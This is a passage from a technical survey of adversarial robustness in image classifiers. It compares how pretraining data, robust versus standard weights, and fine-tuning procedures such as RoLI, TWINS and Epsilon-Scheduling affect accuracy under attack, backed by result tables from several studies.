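Most developers who care about attacks would also use adversarial training on their own task, which could make up for starting from non-robust weights. *TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on three datasets with relatively few images per class. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 at 8/255 from random weights, standard ImageNet-1K weights, and the robust ImageNet-1K weights released by Salman and colleagues. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-10.

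| Target task | Random weights | Standard weights | Robust weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 49.0% / 31.8% | 64.7% / 39.9% | 75.9% / 48.4% |
| 200 bird species | 12.4% / 3.7% | 53.3% / 19.7% | 65.7% / 26.6% |
| 120 dog breeds | 7.3% / 3.6% | 42.0% / 13.3% | 60.1% / 19.8% |

Standard pretraining raised robust accuracy by 8 to 16 points, and adversarial pretraining added another 6 to 9. The extra gain can't come from more data, because both networks learned from the same ImageNet images. But adversarial pretraining with three attack steps uses about four times as much computation per image as standard pretraining, so the comparison doesn't control for computation.

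The strength of the attack used in pretraining also seems to matter. On CIFAR-100, ordinary adversarial fine-tuning reached 24.8% accuracy under AutoAttack from weights pretrained at 1/255 and 27.7% from weights pretrained at 8/255. Weights pretrained at 4/255 reached only 23.5%, so accuracy didn't rise steadily with attack strength.

Robust weights give less impressive results on CIFAR-10, where target images are plentiful. Ziquan Liu and colleagues reached 48.5% accuracy under AutoAttack with plain adversarial fine-tuning and 50.3% with TRADES. An early-stopped Wide ResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 alone had already reached 50.8%. The Wide ResNet is a larger network, but the comparison suggests that robust pretraining helps most when target images are scarce.

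Hua and colleagues ran the broadest test of the starting weights. They adversarially fine-tuned two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and on about 14,600 images from Caltech-256. For each model, they compared standard ImageNet-1K weights with weights adversarially trained on ImageNet-1K at 4/255.

They also compared six ways of fine-tuning: full fine-tuning, linear probing, and four methods that keep most or all of the pretrained weights fixed and train the last layer along with a small number of other parameters. An adapter is a small module added to each layer. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds the product of two much smaller matrices to some of the weight matrices. Bias tuning changes only the constants that each layer adds to its outputs. Visual prompt tuning gives each layer ten extra learned inputs.

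The table gives robust accuracy under PGD-10 from standard weights, then from robust weights.

| Fine-tuning method | ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | ViT-B, Caltech-256 | Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | Swin-B, Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 50.5% / 51.6% | 25.9% / 36.7% | 51.8% / 59.1% | 34.8% / 49.1% |
| Adapter | 29.1% / 52.6% | 10.9% / 46.5% | 32.8% / 55.7% | 10.3% / 52.7% |
| LoRA | 47.7% / 56.3% | 1.1% / 45.2% | 47.7% / 56.9% | 0.3% / 50.3% |
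| Bias tuning | 31.2% / 52.9% | 16.1% / 47.2% | 35.0% / 56.9% | 1.4% / 52.4% |
| Visual prompt tuning | 31.4% / 54.3% | 9.9% / 46.8% | 35.1% / 57.4% | 18.4% / 53.1% |
| Linear probing | 0.2% / 35.8% | 0.5% / 48.2% | 1.6% / 37.3% | 0.6% / 54.5% |

Robust weights did better than standard weights in all 24 comparisons. Linear probing from standard weights never reached 2%, because training a new last layer doesn't make the features beneath it more stable. Linear probing from robust weights was the best of the six methods on Caltech-256 and the worst on CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and colleagues had also found that a frozen, adversarially pretrained network kept much of its robustness on CIFAR-10.

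Robust weights help less when fine-tuning can change the whole network and has plenty of training images. With full fine-tuning, their advantage for ViT-B was 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 on Caltech-256, which has far fewer training images. For Swin-B, it was 7.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.4 on Caltech-256. Robust pretraining is therefore close to essential for methods that leave most weights fixed, but its value for full fine-tuning depends on the task and the network.

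Some of the lowest scores also come from training runs that failed altogether. For example, Swin-B with LoRA and standard weights had 0.3% accuracy on Caltech-256 even without an attack. Hua and colleagues tried several learning rates and weight-decay values, but a different schedule might have prevented these failures.

### Keeping the robustness during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning normally begins with a random last layer on top of the pretrained backbone. This layer's early errors cause large updates throughout the network, which can damage the robust features. Hua and colleagues propose Robust Linear Initialization (RoLI) to address this. They first freeze the backbone and adversarially train the last layer. Then they unfreeze the backbone, or add the adapter or LoRA weights, and continue adversarial training.

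Tests of RoLI on Swin-B covered four fine-tuning methods and five datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-256, and the bird-species and dog-breed datasets. On average, RoLI raised robust accuracy under PGD-10 by 2.44 points and clean accuracy by 3.88. Full fine-tuning gained the most, with robust accuracy rising from 40.0% to 46.3%. Under AutoAttack, the average gain across the four methods was 3.5 points.

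Most of the gain comes from the dog breeds. Without them, the average improvement under PGD-10 is only about 0.7 points. On the dog breeds, RoLI raised the robust accuracy of full fine-tuning from 24.8% to 45.6%, but linear probing alone had already reached 45.5% with the same clean accuracy, so full fine-tuning after RoLI added almost nothing. RoLI mainly avoided the damage caused by fine-tuning from a random last layer.

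The dog pictures are also an unusually easy test of transfer, because they come from ImageNet. A backbone trained on ImageNet-1K has probably seen many of them and learned to tell the breeds apart. On the bird pictures, RoLI improved full fine-tuning by only 0.5 points and made the other three methods worse.

Training the last layer on clean images before full fine-tuning gives part of the benefit of training it adversarially, and takes less compute. On Caltech-256, full fine-tuning reached 49.1% from a random last layer, 52.9% from one trained on clean images and 55.4% from one trained adversarially.

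TWINS protects the backbone differently, through batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer by their average and spread. It trains two copies of the network that share all weights outside this step. One copy rescales with the averages and spreads recorded during robust pretraining, and the other with those of the new images. Each copy receives half of every attacked batch, and only the copy adapted to the new task is kept at the end.

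Across the same five datasets, TWINS raised a robust ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.2 points under AutoAttack and 2.2 points on clean images, compared with plain adversarial fine-tuning. It also reduced robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by 0.8 points between the best epoch and the last with TWINS, compared with 2.4 points with plain adversarial fine-tuning. Ziquan Liu and colleagues also tried two more direct ways of preserving robustness, which were penalising changes to the pretrained features and continuing to train on ImageNet images. Neither raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and both lowered it on Caltech-256.

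*AutoLoRa* (2023), by Xilie Xu, Jingfeng Zhang and Mohan Kankanhalli, also starts from a robust backbone. It adds a low-rank branch to separate the goals of clean and robust accuracy, and sets the learning rate automatically. Its robust accuracy under PGD-10 averaged 39.3% on the five datasets, against 36.4% for TWINS, but its clean accuracy was lower (69.6% against 74.4%).

Both methods used a ResNet-50, whereas RoLI's results come from the larger Swin-B. Plain full fine-tuning of the robust Swin-B averaged 40.0%, more than either method, so a good part of RoLI's lead over them comes from the network.

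### Can a larger collection replace robust pretraining?

Nearly all these comparisons are between models trained on ImageNet-1K, so they show that the training method matters but not that it matters more than the amount of data. To test this, Hua and colleagues repeated their ViT-B experiments with a CLIP image encoder trained on clean images from LAION-2B, which is more than a thousand times the size of ImageNet-1K. They used the same adversarial fine-tuning methods and the same radius of 8/255.

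The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-10.

| Fine-tuning method | CIFAR-10, standard ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-10, CLIP | Caltech-256, standard ImageNet-1K | Caltech-256, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 87.9% / 50.5% | 78.5% / 45.3% | 52.8% / 25.9% | 37.2% / 5.3% |
| Adapter | 64.2% / 29.1% | 58.7% / 28.5% | 46.2% / 10.9% | 8.0% / 6.6% |
| LoRA | 82.4% / 47.7% | 69.4% / 41.0% | 1.0% / 1.1% | 4.9% / 4.9% |
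| Bias tuning | 56.3% / 31.2% | 55.9% / 32.1% | 41.1% / 16.1% | 8.6% / 5.0% |
| Visual prompt tuning | 68.6% / 31.4% | 40.4% / 24.9% | 36.9% / 9.9% | 7.7% / 4.9% |
| Linear probing | 53.0% / 0.2% | 74.9% / 0.0% | 53.8% / 0.5% | 26.1% / 0.5% |

CLIP was less robust than the standard ImageNet-1K network in nine of the twelve comparisons and only slightly more robust in the other three. It was far behind the robust ImageNet-1K network in all twelve. With full fine-tuning on Caltech-256, for example, CLIP reached 5.3% and the robust network reached 36.7%. Hua and colleagues conclude that a smaller robust model is a better starting point than a larger non-robust one.

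This is good evidence that training on many clean images does not by itself make a network robust. The clearest case is linear probing on CIFAR-10, where CLIP's features gave higher clean accuracy than the standard ImageNet features (74.9% against 53.0%) but no robust accuracy.

The results for the other methods are harder to interpret, particularly on Caltech-256. With LoRA, CLIP's accuracy there was exactly 4.86% both with and without the attack, as would be expected if the network gave every image the same answer. Several other runs came close to this. These runs show that CLIP was hard to train with this procedure, but they are weak evidence about how much its features could help under a better one. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) has since reopened the question by finding image–text pretraining promising on small tasks.

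CLIP's poor result could also come from its training on captions, even if pretraining on more images does help. The same explanation could apply to the earlier ImageNet comparison between CLIP weights and random ones.

Yamada and Otani compare pretraining dataset sizes more cleanly, though only for common corruptions. Their Swin-B lost less accuracy to corruptions on object detection and scene labelling when pretrained on ImageNet-22K instead of ImageNet-1K, with the same architecture, image size and type of labels.

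Jiaming Zhang and colleagues show that the content of the pretraining data can matter even when the number of images stays the same. They pretrained networks normally on either 50,000 images from ten animal classes of ImageNet or the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned them on pet photographs. Pretraining on the ImageNet images gave higher clean accuracy (75.9% versus 62.8%) but lower robust accuracy under their weak attack (17.0% versus 26.5%).

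For developers with small datasets, the evidence favours starting from a robust ImageNet-1K network over the standard alternatives tested so far. With full fine-tuning on the smaller tasks, switching from standard to robust weights added 6 to 14 points. Singh and colleagues gained nothing by replacing standard ImageNet-1K weights with standard ImageNet-21K ones, but their target task was ImageNet itself rather than a small dataset. A fairer test would adversarially fine-tune Swin-B on Caltech-256 and the bird species, starting from standard ImageNet-1K, standard ImageNet-22K and robust ImageNet-1K weights. All three are already public, so the experiment would need no new pretraining.

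## How the fine-tuning procedure changes which pretraining looks best

Hua and colleagues found CLIP a worse starting point than a standard ImageNet-1K network when they attacked it at the full radius of 8/255 from the first epoch of fine-tuning. Ngnawé and colleagues argue that this usual procedure wastes much of what a standard backbone has learned. With a fixed radius of 4/255, their CLIP networks had lower robust accuracy than ImageNet networks of the same design in nine of ten comparisons. When they started with clean images and raised the radius gradually, the CLIP networks had higher robust accuracy in seven of the ten.

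Ngnawé and colleagues tested six standard backbones. Four learned from labelled images (ViT-B, Swin-B, ConvNeXt-B and ResNet-50), and two came from CLIP models (a ViT-B and a ConvNeXt-B). The target tasks were Caltech-256, 200 bird species, 120 dog breeds, 196 car models and 100 aircraft variants. Every run updated all the weights for 50 epochs against seven steps of APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adapts its step size. The robust accuracies below come from ten steps of the same attack. They also ran the full AutoAttack on Swin-B for cars and aircraft, which lowered its robust accuracy by at most two points.

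### Fine-tuning that starts late

In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out images starts rising in the first epoch. In adversarial fine-tuning with a fixed perturbation radius of 4/255, it stayed close to zero until about epoch 10 on Caltech-256, about epoch 25 on cars and past epoch 30 on aircraft. In some runs at larger radii, it stayed close to zero for all 50 epochs.

Ngnawé and colleagues measured the delay before learning started as the number of epochs until clean validation accuracy passed 5%, and compared it with final accuracy at radii from 1/255 to 9/255. Networks that started learning later ended with lower clean accuracy, with a correlation stronger than 0.9. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, even a radius of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14 points, and a radius of 4/255 lowered it by at least 10.

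Fine-tuning at the full radius seems to disrupt the backbone's existing features before the new classification layer has learned to use them. When Swin-B trained on cars at a fixed radius, its losses on clean and attacked images stayed almost equal for about 20 epochs, and the loss on attacked images hardly fell.

The correlation doesn't prove that the delay causes the lower accuracy, since a hard task could cause both. Better evidence comes from removing the delay while keeping the backbone, task and number of epochs the same.

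### Raising the radius gradually

The method that Ngnawé and colleagues propose, Epsilon-Scheduling, makes the radius depend on the epoch t:

$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \varepsilon_{\text{target}}\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[2pt] \varepsilon_{\text{target}} & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

They set T₁ to 12 and T₂ to 37. With a target of 4/255, the network trains on clean images for the first 12 epochs. The radius then rises steadily, reaching 1.6/255 at epoch 22 and 3.2/255 at epoch 32, and stays at 4/255 from epoch 37 onwards. The first 12 epochs give the network time to learn the task. In ordinary fine-tuning, even Swin-B on aircraft, their hardest case, reached 90% of its final clean accuracy by epoch 11.

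An earlier paper, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, describes gradually raising the radius over the first 20 epochs when training a transformer from random weights, which improved both clean and robust accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues added the clean phase and applied the method to pretrained networks.

The order of the radii matters more than their average. The schedule's radius averages half the target over 50 epochs. Drawing a random radius between zero and the target each epoch gives the same average but often exposes the network to large perturbations early. With a target of 4/255, the CLIP ConvNeXt-B reached 74.1% robust accuracy on cars with the schedule and 3.9% with random radii.

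Ngnawé and colleagues also varied T₁ and T₂ for Swin-B on cars, again with a target of 4/255.

| Epochs on clean images (T₁) | Full radius from epoch (T₂) | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (fixed radius) | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| 0 | 30 | 78.4% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 37 (default) | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| 25 | 50 | 84.3% | 24.8% |

Switching from clean images to the full radius in one step after epoch 12 destroyed what the network had learned. Raising the radius gradually worked well even without a clean phase, but 25 clean epochs followed by a rise ending at epoch 50 left too little time at large radii. Shorter clean and transition phases than the default gave this network 5.4 points more robust accuracy. Other backbones might also do better with other values, so their results under the default schedule may not be the best they can achieve.

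The learning rate and weight decay were chosen for the fixed radius and reused with the schedule, so better tuning of those settings can't explain the schedule's gains.

### Measuring accuracy at every radius up to the target

The schedule nearly always raises clean accuracy, but sometimes lowers robust accuracy at the target radius. To compare models in such cases, Ngnawé and colleagues introduce expected robustness, the average accuracy over all radii r from zero to the target:

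$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon]}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_{0}^{\varepsilon}\mathrm{Acc}_{r}\;dr$$

Expected robustness is estimated by measuring accuracy at radii in steps of 1/255 and joining the points with straight lines. Suppose a network has 80% accuracy on clean images and 70%, 58%, 45% and 32% at radii of 1/255 to 4/255. The first and last of these five values each have a weight of one eighth and the other three have a weight of one quarter each, so the expected robustness is 57.25%.

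The schedule can improve some measures while worsening another. On dog breeds at 4/255, it raised the clean accuracy of the ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet from 68.9% to 78.4% and its expected robustness from 50.6% to 53.2%, but lowered its robust accuracy from 31.6% to 26.3%.

By this measure, the schedule helped all six backbones on all five tasks, at targets of both 4/255 and 8/255. Expected robustness suits settings where perturbation size varies at random. But an attacker who can use the full radius has no reason to use less, so robust accuracy at the target is still the right measure of worst-case performance.

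### The reversal at 4/255

One ViT-B network was pretrained on ImageNet-1K and the other on LAION-2B, which has more than a thousand times as many images. The ImageNet ConvNeXt-B was trained on ImageNet-22K and then on ImageNet-1K, so its CLIP counterpart, also trained on LAION-2B, had only about 150 times as many images.

The table gives robust accuracy with a fixed radius, then with the schedule.

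| Target task | ViT-B, ImageNet | ViT-B, CLIP | ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 2.8% / 13.2% | 3.3% / 33.9% | 4.5% / 38.0% | 2.5% / 50.7% |
| Caltech-256 | 41.6% / 41.7% | 15.5% / 46.6% | 61.5% / 61.5% | 42.1% / 52.7% |
| Cars | 4.9% / 19.1% | 3.0% / 58.6% | 43.2% / 57.7% | 1.6% / 74.1% |
| Bird species | 15.1% / 23.6% | 3.6% / 35.7% | 47.1% / 45.0% | 14.3% / 42.1% |
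| Dog breeds | 20.0% / 15.7% | 3.3% / 20.9% | 31.6% / 26.3% | 11.3% / 25.9% |
| Average | 16.9% / 22.7% | 5.7% / 39.1% | 37.6% / 45.7% | 14.4% / 49.1% |

With a fixed radius, the CLIP ViT-B was less robust than the ImageNet ViT-B on every task except aircraft, where both failed to learn. With the schedule, it was more robust on all five tasks, by 5 to 40 points. The CLIP ConvNeXt-B was less robust than the ImageNet ConvNeXt-B on every task with a fixed radius. With the schedule, it was more robust on cars and aircraft, about level on dog breeds, and still less robust on Caltech-256 by 9 points and on bird species by 3.

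Higher clean accuracy doesn't fully explain CLIP's lead in the ViT comparison. With the schedule, the CLIP ViT-B was more accurate under attack than the ImageNet ViT-B on Caltech-256 and dog breeds, even though it was less accurate on clean images (74.8% against 78.7% on Caltech-256, and 63.2% against 70.7% on dog breeds). On cars, it kept about two thirds of its correct classifications under attack, while the ImageNet ViT-B kept about a quarter.

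The schedule does favour CLIP in one respect, because it never lowered the robust accuracy of a CLIP network. It lowered robust accuracy at the target radius in 9 of the 30 combinations of backbone and task, by up to about 5 points, and all 9 used ImageNet backbones on Caltech-256, bird species or dog breeds.

A fairer comparison uses the better procedure for each network on each task. The CLIP ViT-B then still leads on all five tasks, averaging 39.1% against 23.5%, but its lead on dog breeds shrinks to 0.9 points. For ConvNeXt-B, CLIP still leads on only two tasks, and its average lead falls to 1.9 points (49.1% against 47.2%). That lead is too small to mean much, because results can vary by a couple of points even in the same setting. Ngnawé and colleagues, for example, list both 29.7% and 31.9% for Swin-B on cars at a fixed 4/255.

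The content of the pretraining images probably matters too. CLIP's largest leads are on cars and aircraft. Web captions often include the exact model of a car or aircraft, while ImageNet has only broad classes for them. The dog pictures come from ImageNet itself, and the CLIP ConvNeXt-B had no lead on them despite its extra two billion pretraining images.

Neither pair isolates the effect of size, because the kind of images and the training signal also differ. The results do show that CLIP's poor performance at a fixed radius is weak evidence of how useful its features are.

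### Results at 8/255 and against robust backbones

At a fixed radius of 8/255, none of these four networks reached 8% robust accuracy on any task except Caltech-256, so ranking them on the other tasks would mean little. With the schedule, they could be compared.

| Target task | ViT-B, ImageNet | ViT-B, CLIP | ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.7% | 25.4% | 28.8% | 34.5% |
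| Caltech-256 | 26.9% | 33.7% | 41.8% | 37.2% |
| Cars | 9.0% | 38.6% | 35.9% | 55.2% |
| Bird species | 9.8% | 18.1% | 24.3% | 22.8% |
| Dog breeds | 5.8% | 8.9% | 9.8% | 11.4% |
| Average | 11.6% | 24.9% | 28.1% | 32.2% |

The CLIP ViT-B again leads on all five tasks, and the CLIP ConvNeXt-B now leads on three, although its margin on dog breeds is only 1.6 points. At this radius, the schedule lowered robust accuracy in only three of the 30 combinations of six backbones and five tasks, by less than 4 points each time.

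Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned networks that had been adversarially pretrained on ImageNet-1K. These networks learned well at a fixed radius, and the schedule usually lowered their robust accuracy. The next table compares them with the CLIP networks at 4/255, using the fixed radius for the adversarially pretrained networks and the schedule for CLIP.

| Starting network | Aircraft | Caltech-256 | Cars |
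|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CLIP | 33.9% | 46.6% | 58.6% |
| ViT-B, adversarial ImageNet-1K | 43.3% | 57.7% | 49.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP | 50.7% | 52.7% | 74.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B, adversarial ImageNet-1K | 62.0% | 67.1% | 68.4% |

The robust networks were 9 to 14 points ahead on aircraft and Caltech-256, but CLIP was 6 to 9 points ahead on cars. On this evidence, robust pretraining is still the safer choice, but it isn't indispensable, contrary to what Ziquan Liu and colleagues concluded in *TWINS*. A large enough collection of relevant clean images can sometimes make up for the lack of adversarial examples in pretraining.

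### Forty backbones on small datasets

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares many more backbones, 40 in total, including several with the same design but different pretraining data. It tests each one with two losses (plain adversarial training and TRADES), three ways of fine-tuning and six datasets, which gives 1,440 configurations. The datasets each have about 1,000 to 7,000 training images and show everyday objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and land use seen from above.

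All training used a fixed perturbation radius of 4/255 per pixel value. The tests covered clean images, common corruptions, and AutoAttack under three limits on the perturbation, one of which was the same as in training.

The benchmark adds up each configuration's accuracy over the six datasets and five kinds of test, so the maximum score is 30 and a difference of 3 equals 10 percentage points of average accuracy. It also calculates a Borda score by ranking the configurations on each pair of dataset and test and adding up the points for each position. The ranks below use the Borda score.

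After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-22K with labels and fine-tuned with TRADES came first, with a summed score of 19.79. A CLIP ConvNeXt-B came fourth, although its summed score of 19.40 was the second highest. The best adversarially pretrained network, also a ConvNeXt-B, came ninth with 16.63.

Adversarially pretrained networks held the top four places after only five epochs of full fine-tuning and the top eight after 50 epochs of linear probing. This fits the earlier evidence that robust weights help most when fine-tuning can't change the network much.

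The rankings under linear probing need some caution. An EfficientNet-B0 with standard pretraining came ninth with a summed score of 0.98, an average accuracy of about 3%, which is little better than guessing. A network that gives nearly every image the same answer loses almost no accuracy under attack, so it can outrank networks that classify clean images well but fail completely on attacked ones.

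This problem affects the difference between short and long fine-tuning less, because the summed scores are also much higher after 50 epochs. The best was 19.79, compared with 7.73 after five epochs and 9.13 with linear probing. For a developer who can fine-tune for 50 epochs, standard pretraining gives the strongest results in the benchmark.

### The same design with different pretraining data

ConvNeXt-B's first place seems to support pretraining on more data, but the overall ranking mixes designs and sizes. The full results allow a closer comparison for four designs. The table gives their summed scores after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, first for TRADES and then for plain adversarial training.

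| Design | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-22K | ImageNet-22K, then 1K | CLIP on LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 16.42 / 14.39 | 19.79 / 15.99 | 17.02 / 15.13 | 19.40 / 15.42 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 15.60 / 14.19 | 15.07 / 13.12 | 16.49 / 8.97 | not tested |
| ViT-B | 12.50 / 11.31 | 9.20 / 8.74 | 7.77 / 7.51 | 12.83 / 8.55 |
| ViT-S | 9.14 / 2.74 | 8.26 / 6.48 | 8.69 / 6.10 | not tested |

With TRADES, pretraining on ImageNet-22K instead of ImageNet-1K raised ConvNeXt-B's average accuracy by 11 percentage points but lowered ViT-B's by about the same amount. ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S also did slightly worse. Across both losses, pretraining on ImageNet-22K gave better results in three of the eight comparisons and worse results in five. The winning configuration therefore shows that a larger labelled dataset can help one network a lot, but not that it helps in general.

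Network size alone does not explain which models gained from the larger collection, ImageNet-22K. ConvNeXt-B gained and the smaller ConvNeXt-T did not, but ViT-B, which is about as large as ConvNeXt-B, did worse with ImageNet-22K under both losses.

Some of these differences may come from tuning. The summed score of the ConvNeXt-T pretrained on both ImageNet collections fell by 7.5 when plain adversarial training replaced TRADES, while the other two ConvNeXt-Ts lost less than 2. That drop is more than twice the ConvNeXt-B's gain from ImageNet-22K. Also oddly, an adversarially pretrained DeiT-S, a small transformer, scored 13.21 with TRADES, while an adversarially pretrained ViT-B with about four times as many weights scored 9.28.

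The benchmark allowed 140 minutes of hyperparameter search for every configuration, so larger networks got fewer attempts. This reflects the limits developers face, but a low score can therefore come from a poor learning rate instead of poor pretraining.

Further training on ImageNet-1K probably didn't erase a benefit of ImageNet-21K in the comparison by Singh and colleagues. They used ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B, and in the present results ImageNet-22K did worse than ImageNet-1K for both models even without that extra step. The extra step did remove most of ImageNet-22K's advantage for ConvNeXt-B, lowering the score from 19.79 to 17.02 with TRADES.

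CLIP's ranking depends on the fine-tuning loss. With plain adversarial training, the CLIP ViT-B scored 2.8 below the ImageNet-1K ViT-B, but with TRADES it scored 0.3 above it. TRADES includes a loss on clean images, so the network can start learning the task immediately, even when the attack uses the full radius. TRADES may provide part of the benefit of Epsilon-Scheduling, although nobody has tested the two together on these backbones.

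The two studies got different results for the CLIP ConvNeXt-B. Ngnawé and colleagues found it far less robust than the ImageNet version after plain adversarial training at a fixed 4/255. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, the same public weights scored almost equally with that loss and radius, at 15.42 for CLIP and 15.13 for ImageNet. The benchmark used separate learning rates for the backbone and the new classification layer, and spent 140 minutes searching for them instead of 30. Careful tuning may therefore prevent some of the failures that the schedule was designed to fix. But the summed scores also include clean images, corruptions and easier tasks, so they don't show whether CLIP learned the car and aircraft tasks well.

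None of these summed scores isolates robust accuracy at 4/255, the measure most other studies use. A larger pretraining dataset could improve accuracy on clean or corrupted images without improving it under attack, so the advantage of ImageNet-22K for ConvNeXt-B may be larger or smaller on that measure. Fine-tuning ConvNeXt-B from ImageNet-1K, ImageNet-22K and LAION-2B weights, with the same schedule and a separate learning-rate search for each, would give a much clearer answer.

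### Other recent studies of fine-tuning

The choice of which weights to update also matters. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, first run one epoch of adversarial training and record the average size of each weight's gradient. They then update only the 5% of weights with the largest gradients.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ViT-B trained this way was more robust than one with all its weights updated, under all four attacks tested. It also beat LoRA by 2.8 points under PGD-20. For ViT-S and Swin-B, the method came close to full fine-tuning. In a separate test on an adversarially fine-tuned ViT-B, zeroing the 5% of weights with the largest gradients cut robust accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7%, while zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.5%.

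This is more evidence that the fine-tuning procedure can change the result even when the pretraining data stays the same. It also suggests that methods that train few weights can work from a standard backbone if they choose the weights well. But all the backbones were pretrained on ImageNet-1K, so the experiments can't show whether sparse updates would work better with a larger pretraining dataset.

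John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, compared a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a MobileNetV2 on four small-image datasets. They fine-tuned only on clean images and attacked the finished networks, so their results don't cover adversarial fine-tuning. They also don't compare pretraining datasets, because all three networks were pretrained on ImageNet. Their PGD attack was probably too weak as well. The ResNet-50 kept at least 23% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radii up to 0.5, but a radius of 8/255, about one-sixteenth as large, is enough to reduce a normally trained network's accuracy to 0%.

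## Whether pretraining without labels gives the same benefit

Unlabelled photographs are the cheapest images to collect, so developers could enlarge their pretraining sets at little cost if pretraining on them worked as well as pretraining on labelled ones. Carmon and colleagues showed that adding unlabelled images to adversarial training helps. Pretraining on them requires a self-supervised task, in which the right answer comes from the image itself rather than from a human label or, as in AdvXL, a caption.

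Most experiments on pretraining without labels use the same images for pretraining and fine-tuning, so any gain comes from the pretraining task and doesn't show whether more data helps.

### Attacking a task that has no labels

Rotation prediction is one of the simplest self-supervised tasks. A program turns each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to identify the angle, which requires some knowledge of what objects look like the right way up. The adversarial version is ordinary adversarial training with the angle r in place of the class label:

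$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,r}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,R_r(x)+\delta,\,r)\right]$$

Here R_r(x) is the image x rotated by r. After this pretraining, the developer replaces the layer that predicts angles with a classification layer and fine-tunes on labelled images.

Tianlong Chen and colleagues tested this idea and two other pretraining tasks in *Adversarial Robustness*. In the jigsaw task, the network predicts how the pieces of an image were shuffled. In Selfie, it chooses the patch that belongs in a gap in the image. They pretrained the first three blocks of a ResNet-50 on the CIFAR-10 training images, then adversarially fine-tuned the whole network on the same images. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 and the fine-tuning epoch from which they took the final weights.

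| Pretraining task | Pretraining on clean images | Pretraining on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2%, epoch 99 | – |
| Selfie | 50.4%, epoch 60 | 51.1%, epoch 50 |
| Rotation | 51.0%, epoch 45 | 50.4%, epoch 46 |
| Jigsaw | 50.9%, epoch 46 | 49.6%, epoch 48 |

Adversarial Selfie pretraining gave the best result, 3.83 points above the network without pretraining. Chen and colleagues concluded that adversarial fine-tuning provides most of the robustness, while robust pretraining mainly speeds up the fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, every adversarially pretrained network had 0% robust accuracy. When they froze the rotation-pretrained blocks and trained only the remaining layers, robust accuracy was 18.2% with ordinary training and 45.1% with adversarial training.

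Attacking the images during pretraining contributed very little to the gain. Averaged over the three tasks, networks pretrained on attacked images were 0.4 points less robust than those pretrained on clean images. Both needed about half as many epochs of fine-tuning as the network without pretraining.

Even the 3.83-point gain may overstate the benefit. Chen and colleagues kept the weights with the best clean accuracy, which for the network without pretraining came at epoch 99 of 100. By then, robust overfitting had probably lowered its robust accuracy. Adversarial Selfie pretraining added only 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on CIFAR-100 in a later experiment that used a ResNet-18, TRADES, and weights chosen by robust accuracy on held-out images.

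### Pretraining or an extra loss

A developer can also train on the self-supervised task and the classification task at the same time. To separate the effects of pretraining and joint training, Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021), in *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They pretrained it to predict image rotation under either an ℓ₂ or a per-pixel attack, then ran adversarial training with or without an added rotation loss. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255.

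| Pretraining | Plain adversarial training | With the rotation loss added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 48.1% |
| Rotation, ℓ₂ attack | 45.9% | 47.4% |
| Rotation, per-pixel attack | 43.7% | 47.2% |

The added loss raised robust accuracy by 4.1 points without pretraining, and also pretraining the model brought no further gain. Pretraining alone helped in one case but not in the other, where the result dropped by 0.3 points. That drop means little, because another run of the baseline gave 44.7%.

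The added loss worked best when the attacker tried to raise both losses at once, with a gain of 3.4 points over the 44.7% baseline. When the attack targeted only classification, the gain was 1.1 points. Kucer and colleagues compare this to training against several attackers. *Unleashing the Power of Contrastive Self-Supervised Visual Models via Contrast-Regularized Fine-Tuning* (2021) also describes gains in clean and robust accuracy from adding a contrastive loss during adversarial fine-tuning.

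### Contrastive pretraining

Contrastive learning trains a network to match two altered versions of the same image. SimCLR, a widely used method, crops and recolours each image twice at random, so a batch of n images gives 2n "views". The network turns each view i into a vector zᵢ. If p(i) is the other view of the same image, the loss for view i is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_{p(i)})/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau\right)}$$

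where sim is the cosine similarity and τ a temperature, as in the CLIP loss. A second view of the image takes the place of the caption.

The attack works as it does with captions, altering the views to make the right match less likely.

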